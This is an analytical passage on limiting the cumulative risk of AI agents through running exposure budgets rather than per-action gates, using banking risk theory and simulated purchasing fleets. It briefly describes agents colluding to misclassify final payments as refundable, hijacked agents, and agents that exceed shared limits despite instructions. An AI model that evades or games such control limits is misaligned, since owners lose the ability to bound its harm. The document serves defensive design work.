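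A complete total would therefore have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Credit Suisse could have reduced its losses using what it already knew, though it would still have had to guess how many shares the other brokers would sell.

The same problem can occur within one company. Suppose three managers each let an agent place orders with up to $2,000 at risk, and all three agents use the same spreadsheet. If the company is willing to risk only $2,000 in total, each manager can stay within that limit while the company risks $6,000. A single running total of the amount at risk, which every approval process checks and updates, would prevent this. A company can set one up more easily than rival banks can because it owns all the records.

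When agents belong to different companies but use the same model or react to the same price alert, no single owner can add up the combined exposure. Banking supervisors have a similar problem. Pozdyshev and colleagues report that several supervisors are considering or developing automated tools, including ones that compare the groups of connected borrowers that different banks declare.

Archegos's brokers at least had the same client name in their records and could value its positions in dollars every day. Two teams whose agents rely on the same faulty spreadsheet may have saved it under different names, and one may measure its exposure in dollars while the other counts customer records. To track their combined exposure, they first have to recognise that the files are the same and agree how much a lost record is worth.

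## When judging each action separately is enough

Banks avoid much of the work of keeping a running total when they calculate their minimum capital, because the rules let them set an amount for each loan separately. If that method also works for agents, it is probably the best argument for a per-action gate.

### The conditions for pricing a loan alone

Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, asked when a bank can judge each loan separately and still hold enough capital to cover its value-at-risk. Banks wanted such a method because managers dislike a system in which a loan that was profitable one day becomes unprofitable the next only because the bank has made other loans. An agent's users might similarly object if a gate approved a refund on Monday and refused an identical one on Tuesday.

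Gordy proved that a loan's contribution to the portfolio's value-at-risk is independent of the other loans only if a single common factor, such as the state of the economy, causes all the correlation between loans, and no loan makes up more than a negligible share of the portfolio.

The usual version of the model uses normal distributions, and it works the same way for actions as for loans. Give each action a score of

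√r M + √(1 − r) Z,

where M is the common factor and Z is the action's own luck. Both are independent standard normal variables, so any two scores have correlation r. The action fails if its score falls below N⁻¹(p), where N is the normal distribution function, and this happens with probability p. Once M is known, the chance of failure becomes

N((N⁻¹(p) − √r M)/√(1 − r)).

If there are enough small actions, their individual luck averages out, and the share that fails is almost exactly this number. A lower M always means more failures. The worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes for the whole set are therefore the worst 1 in 1,000 values of M, which lie below −N⁻¹(q) with q = 99.9%. At that boundary, the share of actions that fail is

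N((N⁻¹(p) + √r N⁻¹(q))/√(1 − r)).

With p = 1% and r = 0.2, the expression inside the outer brackets is about −1.06, so 14.6% of the actions fail together. If the actions were independent, the share would stay close to 1%. A correlation of 0.2 between scores produces a correlation of only about 0.024 between failures, which an owner reviewing past records could easily dismiss as zero.

Each action can have its own charge because the bad state is the same for every portfolio. An action with these numbers adds 14.6% of its stake to the value-at-risk, whatever else the agent has done.

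This no longer holds when there is a second factor. Suppose an agent has placed 1,000 orders with $100 at risk on each, all using one price list that has a 1% chance of being wrong. The 99.9% value-at-risk is $100,000. Another order from the same list raises it by $100. An order from a second, independent list with the same chance of error leaves it unchanged, because both lists are wrong only 1 time in 10,000. If the first 1,000 orders had used the second list, these effects would be reversed. A gate that receives only the new order therefore cannot calculate how much that order adds to the value-at-risk.

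### The charges still need a total

Gordy's guarantee compares the portfolio's total loss with the sum of the charges. The theorem lets a bank calculate each charge separately, but the bank still has to add them up and hold that much capital.

Suppose an agent issues $10 refunds that the company cannot get back, each with a 1% chance of being a mistake, and r is again 0.2. The charge is $1.46 a refund, and a gate can calculate it without information about other refunds. If the company will accept a loss of $10,000 at the 99.9% level, just under 6,900 refunds reach that limit. The next refund has the same charge as the first, so only a running total shows that the gate should refuse it.

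The formula also tends to understate rare failures that happen together, as value-at-risk does. For an action with a 1-in-2,000 chance of failing, the charge falls from about 13% of the stake when r is 0.9 to 1.5% when r is 0.99. Gordy shows that charges based on expected shortfall never fall as the actions become more dependent on the common factor, and that under the same assumptions these charges also don't depend on the rest of the portfolio.

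### How large the errors are

No real portfolio meets either condition exactly. Gordy found that the error from having too few loans shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of loans, so a bank can correct for it with a simple surcharge. The surcharge matters most when defaults are rare. A bank with 200 equal loans needed twice the capital the formula gave when each loan had a 0.06% chance of default, but less than 3% more when each had a 6.25% chance. Gordy found no similarly simple correction for having more than one common factor.

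Tarashev and Zhu (2007), in *Modelling and calibration errors in measures of portfolio credit risk*, measured both problems. They took estimated default risks and correlations for nearly 11,000 companies from a model with 120 common factors and treated them as the truth. They then simulated 3,000 portfolios of 1,000 equal loans and 3,000 of 200 equal loans. For each portfolio, they compared the capital needed to cover unexpected losses 99.9% of the time with the amount given by the single-factor formula. They also tested the effect of a bank using the right formula with the wrong inputs.

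| Source of error | Effect on the calculated capital |
|---|---|
| Treating many common factors as one | About 1% too low |
| Treating 1,000 loans as infinitely many | 5% too low |
| Treating 200 loans as infinitely many | 19% too low |
| Giving every pair of loans the same correlation | 12% too high |
| Average correlation wrong by one percentage point | About 8% too high or too low |
| Estimating correlations from ten years of monthly data | Up to 30% off in 95% of cases |
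| Underestimating how often extreme shared events occur | Correct amount is 22–86% higher |

The theorem's two conditions therefore cause fairly small errors for a large loan portfolio. Poor estimates of correlation and extreme events cause much larger ones.

Using a single factor produces an error of only 1% because one well-chosen factor reproduced the average correlation almost perfectly and captured about three-quarters of the variation between pairs. But the researchers chose that factor using the correlations of the whole portfolio. Tarashev and Zhu point out that a bank needs this wider information to estimate how strongly a loan depends on the common factor. A loan officer can calculate the charge from the loan's own figures, but someone must first study the other loans to produce one of those figures.

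### What the conditions require of an agent

The first condition holds if an agent's failures nearly all have the same underlying cause. This may be roughly true of a company that uses one model to decide thousands of similar refunds, where the main uncertainty is how well the model handles that kind of request. The second condition holds if every refund is a tiny part of the total.

Gordy's result still holds when some loans share an extra risk of their own, as long as those loans together are a negligible share of the portfolio. Likewise, the owner can ignore a faulty product description that affects ten refunds out of 10,000, but not one that affects 3,000.

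The typical purchasing agent fails both tests. It might use two or three unrelated spreadsheets to place twenty orders in a week, with one order accounting for a third of the money. Tarashev and Zhu describe a similar case with two groups of loans, each dependent on its own independent factor. The single-factor formula gives too little capital for such a portfolio, and the shortfall is largest when the groups are the same size.

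The 1% error for companies is therefore a poor guide to the error for agents. A recession hurts most companies to some extent, which is why one factor can stand in for 120. Nothing equivalent makes two spreadsheets go wrong together. Even ten years of monthly data on companies left errors of up to 30%, and an agent's owner will usually have far less data.

### A stricter limit on each action

A per-action gate can limit the total loss if its threshold is low enough. If the shop's owner will risk $2,000 a week and expects twenty orders, the gate could refuse any order that puts more than $100 at risk. Even if all twenty orders went wrong, the loss would not exceed $2,000.

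Judging each action separately is enough when the owner knows the number of actions in advance and something enforces that number, as in a payroll run with exactly 200 payments. The shop's agent, however, could place more orders than the owner expected. If the owner adds a rule that stops the agent after twenty orders, the gate no longer judges each order on its own, because the software now keeps a count.

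Owners often cannot predict how much an agent will do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the longest 1 in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. Time is only a rough guide to the number of actions, but a sixtyfold difference makes it hard to choose a sensible n. An owner who plans for the longest runs will set a limit that is far too strict for ordinary ones.

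The stricter threshold also blocks useful work. Suppose the agent wants to place eighteen orders with $20 at risk on each and one with $1,500 at risk. The owner would accept the total of $1,860, but the $100 limit rules out the large order. It also rules out every one of the original orders with $300 at risk, although the owner would accept six of them. One of the alternatives that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated gives each agent a fixed share of the tolerance. This also wastes some of the tolerance, because a busy agent can't use what an idle one leaves.

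### A bet worth refusing once and taking a hundred times

Judging each action separately can also be too cautious when the risks are small and independent. In 1963 Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered to colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but he offered to play if he could make a hundred such bets.

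The colleague's reasoning is appealing. A single bet loses money half the time, but a hundred independent bets earn $5,000 on average and lose money overall only if the colleague wins 33 or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. A gate that refused any action with a 50% chance of losing $100 would refuse all hundred bets.

Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, nevertheless argued that the colleague was inconsistent. Suppose someone who maximises average utility would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to. After 99 bets, that person would want to refuse the last one, whatever the earlier results. Promising to play 100 bets is therefore worse than promising to play 99, which is worse than promising to play 98, and so on down to none. Samuelson added that the argument fails if winning early bets would make the person willing to accept later ones.

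The theorem shows that the two answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. For most people, the mistake is probably refusing the single bet. A person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would accept it if they had more than $200. A company that refuses such risks one at a time is probably treating each $100 as if it were all the money it had, and it gives up an average of $50 each time.

Samuelson thought the colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. A hundred bets at the original stakes raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000, while a hundred bets that each risk $1 to win $2 keep it at $100. The smaller bets also keep the average profit at $50 and cut the chance of losing money to the same 1 in 2,300. A per-action gate cannot distinguish adding from dividing. An agent that requests a $10 order may be splitting a $1,000 purchase among a hundred independent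 suppliers, which makes the owner safer, or it may be adding a hundredth order on top of all the others.

### Narrow bracketing

Narrow bracketing is economists' term for the habit of judging each choice without regard to the others. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) that it can lead to combinations of choices that no one who prefers more money to less would pick. They gave people two decisions on the same sheet and told them both would count.

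- The first was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of winning £10.
- The second was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people prefer a sure gain but would gamble to avoid a sure loss. In one example, those two choices together give a 25% chance of winning £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give the same chances of winning £2.50 and losing £7.50, which is 10p better in either case.

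With real money at stake, 28% of the 53 participants picked the worse combination. Another 45 people saw the same options already added together, as a single choice among four combinations, and none picked the worse one. In a survey of the US public with larger, imaginary sums, the share who picked it fell from 66% to 6% when the options were combined.

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate from the survey answers that about 89% of people bracket narrowly. They assumed that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is clearly false, but the result barely changed when they let this attitude differ between broad and narrow bracketers. Mathematical skill made little difference. In another pair of choices, 29% of people picked the worse combination even when they saw the totals, and the researchers could not explain why.

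They prove that this can happen to almost any narrow bracketer, even when the risks are independent. A company can make the same mistake with two gates. Suppose one gate approves paying $70 to remove a 5% chance of losing $1,000, while another rejects paying $60 to remove an identical, independent risk. If the company reversed both decisions, it would still carry one such risk but have $10 more. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but the company loses $10 because the two gates apply different standards of caution.

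Judging independent risks separately is enough only for a person whose caution never changes with gains or losses. Such a person values a total outcome x at −e^(−ax), where a measures caution. If two independent risks have outcomes x and y, then e^(−a(x + y)) equals e^(−ax) times e^(−ay), and the average of that product is the product of the averages. The best choice for each risk is therefore also the best for all of them together.

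Few owners are like this. Someone who can afford to lose $2,000 but no more will not mind losing the first $300 much, but will care a great deal about the $300 that crosses the limit. The argument also requires independence, because the average of the product no longer equals the product of the averages when risks are correlated.

### Where a per-action gate is enough

**Fully reversible actions.** If an action leaves no residual loss, a thousand such actions leave none either, so the owner has no cumulative loss to track. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by what it takes to undo them. Some change nothing; some can be reversed exactly, usually with little effort; some can only be compensated for at a cost; and some have effects that can't be repaired.

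Most agent actions seem close to harmless. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents, and a model working from limited context judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The sample included calls that only fetch information. It also combined agents from thousands of customers, so it doesn't show whether the irreversible calls are spread thinly or concentrated in a few runs. Even so, the result suggests that an owner could leave most tool calls to a simple gate and keep an account only for the rest.

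A small repair cost, unlike a zero cost, can add up over many actions. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action reversible within a budget k if later steps can undo its outcomes for at most k, and proposes treating actions with a small guaranteed k as lower consequence. That is sensible for one action, but undoing a thousand actions at $5 each could cost $5,000. The guarantee also has to hold when the agent needs to undo many actions at once, a condition the supplier's refunds in the stock-ordering example don't meet.

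Correlation does not matter if the largest possible number of actions times the largest possible loss on each is below the tolerance. A shop with a $2,000 tolerance could let a gate approve orders separately, each with $300 at risk, if the agent could not place more than six a week, because the losses would total at most $1,800. Correlation also does not matter when each action settles before the next begins, as with the Kelly bettor's one-by-one bets, provided the limit is reduced by any losses so far.

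Approving actions one at a time can work for a larger number of actions when they are independent, but the chance of a large loss still grows with that number. In the earlier example of 100 independent actions a week, a loss of ten units or more was almost impossible. With 300, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. An owner who relies on independence therefore needs to know roughly how many actions the agent takes, and needs good evidence that the actions have no common cause.

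**Catastrophic actions.** If a single action could cause a loss the owner can't bear, the gate should refuse it even when nothing else is at risk. For example, it should refuse a request to delete the only copy of a customer database, and it can do so without checking the agent's earlier actions.

An exposure budget can do worse than a simple gate when a single action has a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose an action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million. Its average loss is $1,000 and its 95% value-at-risk is zero, so software that deducted either figure from an unused $2,000 budget would allow the action. A gate that refused every action with a possible loss above $2,000 would stop it.

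## A running account that charges each action before it happens

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's irreversibility budget, designed for fleets of agents, is the most direct answer so far to cumulative exposure. Trusted software sits between the agents and the outside world. It assigns each action a charge before the action happens, adds the charge to a running account, and blocks the action if the account would exceed its limit.

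The main example is the fleet of fifty purchasing agents mentioned earlier. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. The company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay well below that figure. Then a supplier's price alert gives all fifty a reason to buy at once.

### Classifying the action

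The software first has to establish what kind of action an agent is proposing, because a draft order puts far less at risk than a signed long-term contract. It uses a registry rather than the agent's own description. The registry lists the evidence that identifies each class of action, such as the tool making the call, the tool's signed specification, and the address and format of the request. A receipt later confirms what happened. A hijacked agent can still propose a final payment, but it can't lower the charge by calling the payment refundable. If the software can't classify a request from the registry, it applies the highest charge of any class the request could belong to. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) likewise bases the class on the tool's specification, not the model's wording.

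Labels that come with a tool are not a safe substitute. In a blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, treat labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" as hints, since a tool marked read-only can still delete files. Under the standard, agent software should treat labels from untrusted suppliers as unreliable and assume that an unlabelled tool may destroy data. So someone has to check the records before an owner relies on them to set charges, and a mistake in the registry will put the wrong charge on every action of the affected class.

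### Setting the charge

The charge is the 95% value-at-risk of the action's residual loss, so that loss has a 5% chance of exceeding the charge.

In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the share varies from one purchase to the next. The chance of losing more than a share x of the value is

(1 − x)⁷ + 7x(1 − x)⁶.

This falls to 5% at about x = 0.52, so the software charges each purchase 52% of its price. The average loss is only 25%, so most purchases lose the company much less than the amount charged.

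A real company would start from a cautious figure in the tool's specification, adjust it by replaying old records, and check it against receipts that show how much money came back.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an agent wants to place a $30,000 order. The charge is 0.52 × $30,000, or $15,600. The software checks three accounts, one each for the agent, the workflow (the larger job the agent is helping with) and the whole organisation. The $250,000 limit comes from the study, and the other figures are illustrative.

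| Account | Limit | Charged so far | With this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $30,000 | $7,800 | $23,400 |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $120,000 | $135,600 |
| Organisation | $250,000 | $232,000 | $247,600 |

The order fits in all three accounts, so the software reserves $15,600 in each. It checks and reserves in one indivisible step, so no other agent can claim the same money in between. If any account had lacked room, the software would have reserved nothing.

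The agent then sends the order. If it goes through, the software confirms the reservation and the $15,600 becomes committed exposure. If the agent drops the order, or someone cancels it at no cost, the software releases the money in all three accounts.

Next, an agent in another workflow asks to place a $15,000 order. The order's charge of $7,800 would take the organisation's account to $255,400. The software refuses, although the agent and its workflow would both stay within their own limits and the order is half the size of the one it just allowed. It can also pass the request to a person, who may grant a separate, recorded allowance without raising the ordinary limit.

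The software can react before the account is full. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compare a shrinking budget to a computer running short of memory. As room runs out, the software can estimate each action's exposure more cautiously, favour more valuable actions or group requests for approval.

### Why checking is not enough

A program that checks the account without reserving the cost of an action can fail when several agents share the account. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, demonstrated this with three agents that shared a limit on model spending of 60 units, where each agent's call cost 23. Each agent checked for room, made its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units. This happened in 30 of 30 trials. It happened in none of the trials where the program let only one agent at a time check the account and reserve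 its cost. The trials were almost identical, so they show how the fault works but not how common it is. Khan also found the fault in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget problems reported in public agent software.

Reserving budget in advance can block actions that would have fit within it. Each agent in the experiment had to reserve 31 units because the program could not know beforehand exactly how many a call would use. Two reservations came to 62, so only one agent could proceed, although two calls would have used only 46. An exposure budget also ties up room it turns out not to need, and does so for longer, because a company may wait weeks to learn what it lost on a purchase.

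Showing agents the running total doesn't replace enforcement either. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes teams of three agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. Without a live count, they exceeded the limit in all five runs. With one, they still exceeded it in four out of five. They never exceeded it when the surrounding software refused the twenty-first command. Five runs per version is a small test, but the result is plausible, since each agent usually has a good reason for its next command. An owner should not expect to enforce a limit on exposure by writing it into the agents' instructions.

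Sometimes the software can't tell whether an action happened, such as when an agent sends an order and the connection drops before the supplier replies. If the software releases the reservation but the order went through, the account will understate the company's exposure. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, charges the full reserved amount in such cases unless it can obtain a better measurement. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) adds that software should never release a reservation just because time has passed.

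Mohammadi and Bindschaedler list the expiry of stale reservations as one way to free up room. Expiry is harmless if the agent never sent the order, but if it might have, somebody has to check with the supplier before releasing the reservation.

### The simulated price alert

To test the budget, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the fifty agents over 1,000 time steps. For 50 of those steps, a price alert made each agent 100 times more likely than usual to propose a purchase. The median order was about $15,000. They ran the simulation 300 times with per-action gates, which enforced the $50,000 cap and the rate limit, and 300 times with the shared budget.

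The gates approved every purchase, and the company's losses after recovery passed $250,000 in all 300 runs, averaging about $600,000. The budget kept losses within the tolerance in every run, and they averaged about $120,000, though zero failures in 300 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.3%.

The gap widened as the fleet grew. With the gates alone, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, two hundred exceeded it by a factor of 9.7, and a thousand exceeded it by a factor of 48. With the budget, average losses stayed near $120,000 at every fleet size.

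That figure follows from the software's rule of charging 52% of each order's value to the budget. Orders totaling about $480,000 use up the $250,000 budget, and the company loses 25% of the order value on average, or about $120,000. An agent cannot get around the limit by splitting an order, since one $40,000 order and forty $1,000 orders both use up $20,800. This holds only if the charge is proportional to value. If the software ignored small orders, an agent could avoid the limit by splitting large ones.

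### Why a circuit breaker does worse

A simpler control is a circuit breaker, which adds up actual losses and stops all the agents when the total reaches the tolerance. In the simulation, total losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker registered each loss immediately, and 2.2 times when it registered losses 50 steps late, almost as bad as having no shared limit. The alert lasted only 50 steps, so the agents had already made most of the purchases by the time the breaker registered losses from the first ones.

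The circuit breaker would arguably be better than the budget if losses were known immediately. It stops the agents at $250,000 of real losses, whereas the budget stops them at $250,000 of cautious charges, so the circuit breaker would let them buy about twice as much. The owner would only have to set its limit slightly below the loss they can tolerate. But few of the losses considered here are known immediately. A shop discovers a mistaken stock order when the goods arrive or fail to sell, and a customer may not notice a leaked record for months.

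### What the limit costs

The budget allowed only 14% of the purchases that the alert prompted, or about 17 or 18 of 125 orders. If the alert was right and prices did rise, the company missed most of the savings. The basic rule also handles requests in the order they arrive, so the approved orders came from the fastest agents, which did not necessarily have the best reasons to buy.

Ordinary work before the alert was unaffected, and 93% of it would have gone through even with half the budget. After the alert, the account was full, so routine orders had to wait until the next period, however small or sensible they were.

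Giving each workflow its own smaller limit reduces the damage one can do to the others. In one test, a misbehaving workflow used up the shared budget and the others completed only 48% of their work. Capping each workflow at 60% of the total raised this to 89%. A 5% cap on each agent also prevents any one agent from using up the shared budget, but 5% of the budget is $12,500, so no agent could place an order above about $24,000. In another test, letting a person approve a limited number of extra orders restored 93% of the work after the alert but added $75,000 of exposure.

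The owner also has to decide when the budget refills. When one series of purchases spanned three budget periods, 72% of it got through because the budget refilled each period. A longer-term limit of 1.5 times the tolerance either stopped work altogether or made no difference.

A budget that refills daily can badly understate open exposure. If a company commits $250,000 in charges every trading day and orders take three weeks to settle, it could have $3.75 million of charges outstanding without ever breaching its daily limit. An owner who cares about total exposure should keep each charge in the account until the action settles.

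Charging each action according to its type lets agents do some of the work that would otherwise be lost. On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, the budget let agents buy 1.8 times as much as a cap on the total purchase price did. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types were more alike.

### When the charges are wrong

The account guarantees only that total charges stay within the limit. Losses can still exceed the limit if the charges are wrong, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways the charges could be wrong.

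| What is wrong | Share of runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| The budget is twice the tolerance | up to 33% |
| The alert also cuts recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but charges rise five steps after the alert starts | 39% |
| Colluding agents' final payments pass as refundable | 77% |

Halving the charge brings it to 26% of an order's price, almost exactly the average loss. A full account then holds about $960,000 of orders with an average loss of $240,000, and ordinary variation pushes the total over the $250,000 tolerance about a third of the time. Doubling the budget has the same effect. An owner who charges average losses should therefore expect to exceed the tolerance fairly often.

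Overcharging is safer but can stop work. At four times the correct charge, agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed. An owner will notice refused orders immediately but won't see that charges are too low until the losses arrive, which is a good reason to start with high charges and lower them.

The 59% result is the most worrying, because the alert that makes the agents buy together also makes each purchase harder to undo. The supplier in the stock-ordering example poses the same problem, since it might refuse twenty returns at once. The failure occurred because the alert changed the odds for each purchase, so 52% was no longer a cautious charge. Correlation alone would not have caused it. If every purchase lost the same share, but that share had its usual odds, a full account would exceed the tolerance only when the share was above 52%, which happens 5% of the time.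 Adding up cautious charges already allows for losses that rise and fall together like this.

The purchases that got through during the alert used nearly 60% of the budget. If the company lost 75% of their value and 25% of the value of the other purchases, a full account would lose about $260,000 on average. That is just over the limit, so many runs passed or failed by chance, and the failure rate was neither very low nor close to 100%.

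Raising the charges once the alert began helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. A delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than never reacting. The agents proposed about 2.5 purchases a step during the alert, so they probably used up the account's remaining room in about seven steps. After that, raising the charges made no difference because the full account would have blocked new orders anyway.

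Value-at-risk also ignores rare losses. This simulation could not show that because nearly every simulated purchase lost something. If an agent issued refunds and 1% of them were mistakes, the software would charge nothing for the refunds and the account would never fill up. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say their design does not depend on value-at-risk. For actions that rarely fail, an owner should use expected shortfall or another charge that counts rare losses.

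### What charging for shared causes would need

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler regard charges that account for shared causes as the main unsolved problem. The simplest solution, charging every purchase as if the worst had already happened, would make the company refuse ordinary work every day to prepare for a rare event. If recoveries after the alert are a mirror image of those before it, averaging 25% instead of 75%, the charge rises from 52% to about 95% of the price. Routine orders, which used about 85% of the budget at the old charge, would then need about one and a half times the whole budget.

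A better method has to identify which orders share a cause. This requires recording what each order depends on, as banks must do for connected borrowers. The people who set up a workflow can supply some of this information. The software might infer the rest from a sudden rise in similar requests, although in the simulation it would have very little time to do so.

The software would also need an estimate of how much each cause could worsen the losses. Past records seldom cover such events, so a company could ask its suppliers how many returns they would accept in a week.

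Finally, the charge for a new action would have to depend on what is already in the account. The software could keep a separate total for each event the owner fears. Suppose the company buys from suppliers A and B, and either might stop accepting returns. In the total for "A refuses returns", the software charges A's orders at 95% and B's at 52%. In the total for "B refuses returns", it does the reverse. It allows a new order only if both totals stay below $250,000.

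If the company has $150,000 of orders with each supplier, both totals come to about $220,000 and the software allows the purchases. If it tries to place all $300,000 with A, the first total would reach $285,000, so the software refuses the last orders. Each total is still a simple sum, so the software can reserve, confirm and cancel as before. The method also doesn't need to detect anything quickly. It does not protect the company if both suppliers refuse returns in the same week, or if the cause is not listed.

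The software could also hold each order briefly before sending it. If it waited ten steps, it could detect a rush of similar orders and reprice them before any went out. The delay would suit routine restocking but would cost money during a real price rise.

### How much the simulation proves

The main result follows almost entirely from the chosen numbers. The settings imply about 24 ordinary orders and 125 prompted by the alert, worth about $16,000 each on average. Losing a quarter of their combined value costs about $600,000, 2.4 times the tolerance. The gates limit only single orders and each agent's rate, so they could not have changed the outcome. The simulation clearly shows that per-action gates do not limit a total, but it doesn't show how often real companies get into this position.

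The 48-times overrun depends on a fixed tolerance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the tolerance at $250,000 while increasing the fleet from fifty agents to a thousand. Losses grew in proportion to the fleet, so the overrun rose twentyfold, from 2.4 times to 48. A company that could keep a thousand purchasing agents busy would probably tolerate a larger loss. If its tolerance also grew twentyfold, the overrun would still be 2.4 times.

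By the same arithmetic, average losses under the gates alone reach the tolerance at about 21 agents. A company with ten agents of this kind would not fill the account on a typical day, and might reasonably decide that the budget is not worth the work of maintaining a registry and a set of charges. Agents that placed larger or more frequent orders would reach the limit sooner.

The favourable results also depend on correct charges. The researchers calculated these from the same formula that generated the losses, which no company could do. The demand is also artificial, although their study of agent records suggests that agents often respond alike to a shared trigger. The costs may be overstated, however, because the simulation did not return money to the account when a purchase was refunded. It also did not test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling.

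Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On one computer, with records kept only in memory, reserving and confirming one charge across three accounts took a median of 2.6 microseconds. A practical system would also have to save each entry so that it survives a crash, and coordinate between computers, but even a delay of several milliseconds would hardly matter when an agent spends seconds choosing its next step.

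### Harms that share no unit

So far, every charge has been in dollars. An agent that can place orders, send customer data and restart servers may cause losses that nobody can sensibly add together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that a charge could be a list of amounts in different units, but they did not test this.

Suppose an owner sets weekly limits of $2,000, 1,000 customer records and 30 minutes of downtime. The agent wants to email a report to a contractor, and a mistake would cost $50 and expose 400 records. The software can allow this twice. A third email would bring the total to 1,200 records, so the software refuses it, although $1,900 and all 30 minutes remain.

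With a single account, the owner would have to put a price on each record. An agent that did nothing else could put 1,000 records at risk at $2 each, or 4,000 at 50 cents each. The price would effectively set the privacy limit, and the owner might not realise it. A single account would also let an agent expose more records in a week when it had placed fewer orders, which most customers would find hard to accept.

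*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for comparing deployed language-model systems, makes a similar distinction. It includes mistaken refunds and wasted staff time in the money total because their costs are reasonably clear. It keeps severe medical errors and leaks of sensitive data out of the total and gives them their own limits, so no amount of profit can compensate for exceeding one.

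However, their limits apply to the probability of harm in each request, so they have the same weakness as a per-action gate. The owner also needs a running total of expected leaks or of records at risk.

With separate budgets, one empty budget blocks an action even if all the others are full, so each added unit will probably cause more refusals. The limits also don't account for how bad it would be to reach several of them in the same week. An owner who could survive losing $2,000 or 1,000 records, but not both, would have to set each limit lower. Some actions may have no sensible charge in any unit. Chen's insurance scheme has a person review commitments to outside parties by default, on the grounds that no budget can price going back on such a promise unilaterally.

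### An earlier budget for military agents

Another way to handle different harms is to score them all on one scale. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already proposed an "irreversibility budget" of this kind for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible). The scores add up over a mission, and when the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue.

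Groups of agents also have a collective limit. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones may use up to 5 points each but only 25 in total. Their full allowances would add up to 40, so the collective limit can stop the group while every drone is still within its individual limit.

The score is supposed to reflect how many people or things an action affects, but it is capped at 1. If an irreversible message to one person scores 0.5, the same message to a million people can count at most twice as much. Sahoo acknowledges that the scores still need calibration, and the example is a written scenario that was not tested in an experiment.

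Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that a simple sum suits settings with few agents and close human supervision, but not large fleets whose losses share a cause. The criticism is fair, but their own account also adds up charges, and it failed in 59% of runs when the alert reduced recovery. Its advantages are that it bases each charge on the amount at stake and blocks an action before the limit is passed.

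Sahoo's proposal, unlike theirs, requires the agent to present its planned sequence of calls and the points it expects to use. An account that charges only for the next action can run out halfway through a job, for example after the agent has cancelled the old supplier's contract but before it has signed the new one. By adding up the points for the whole plan first, the software could refuse a job that needs more points than remain before the agent starts it.

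## Other designs that track accumulated risk

Several recent designs, including the irreversibility budget, track the risk an agent accumulates. To compare them, an owner needs to know what each one adds up, which actions and agents share the total, and whether the total is reliable when losses occur together. An insurance-style reserve is the most similar to the irreversibility budget. Other designs count an agent's activity, forecast a particular hazard, or train the model to keep its average cost low.

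### A reserve for each action

Chen's insurance scheme also sets aside a sum before each action. The sum covers only the extra loss the action could cause compared with a safer substitute, which the owner chooses in advance for each of seven classes.

| Class of action | Safe substitute |
|---|---|
| Reading information | The action itself |
| Adding a record | The action itself |
| Small payment or credit | The action itself |
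| Changing a record | Work out the change without making it |
| Irreversible deletion | Log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outside party | Pass it to a person |

Actions in the first three classes go ahead without a reserve. For the rest, the software works in three stages, which Chen calls quote, bind and commit. It first identifies the action and its substitute and estimates the reserve. If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the software deducts it and issues a signed token. Otherwise it carries out the substitute or asks a person. The program that carries out actions accepts the token only if the action, the rules and the data behind the quote are unchanged. For example, if someone has altered the table an agent is trying to delete, the software has to quote again.

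The budget shrinks by the full reserve even if the actual loss is smaller. As with the irreversibility budget, several agents can safely draw on the same account.

### Sharing out the chance of error

Suppose an owner accepts a 5% chance that losses will exceed the reserves at some point in a run of 100 actions. Chen's experiments divide that chance equally, so each action gets 0.05%. The reserve for each action must therefore cover that action's loss with at least 99.95% probability, given everything that has happened so far.

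The guarantee rests on the union bound, a basic rule of probability. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however closely the events are related. If α₁ is the chance that the first reserve falls short, α₂ the chance for the second, and so on, then

chance that any reserve falls short ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α₁₀₀ ≤ 5%.

If no reserve falls short, total losses cannot exceed total reserves, and the budget limits those. The owner never has to estimate a correlation.

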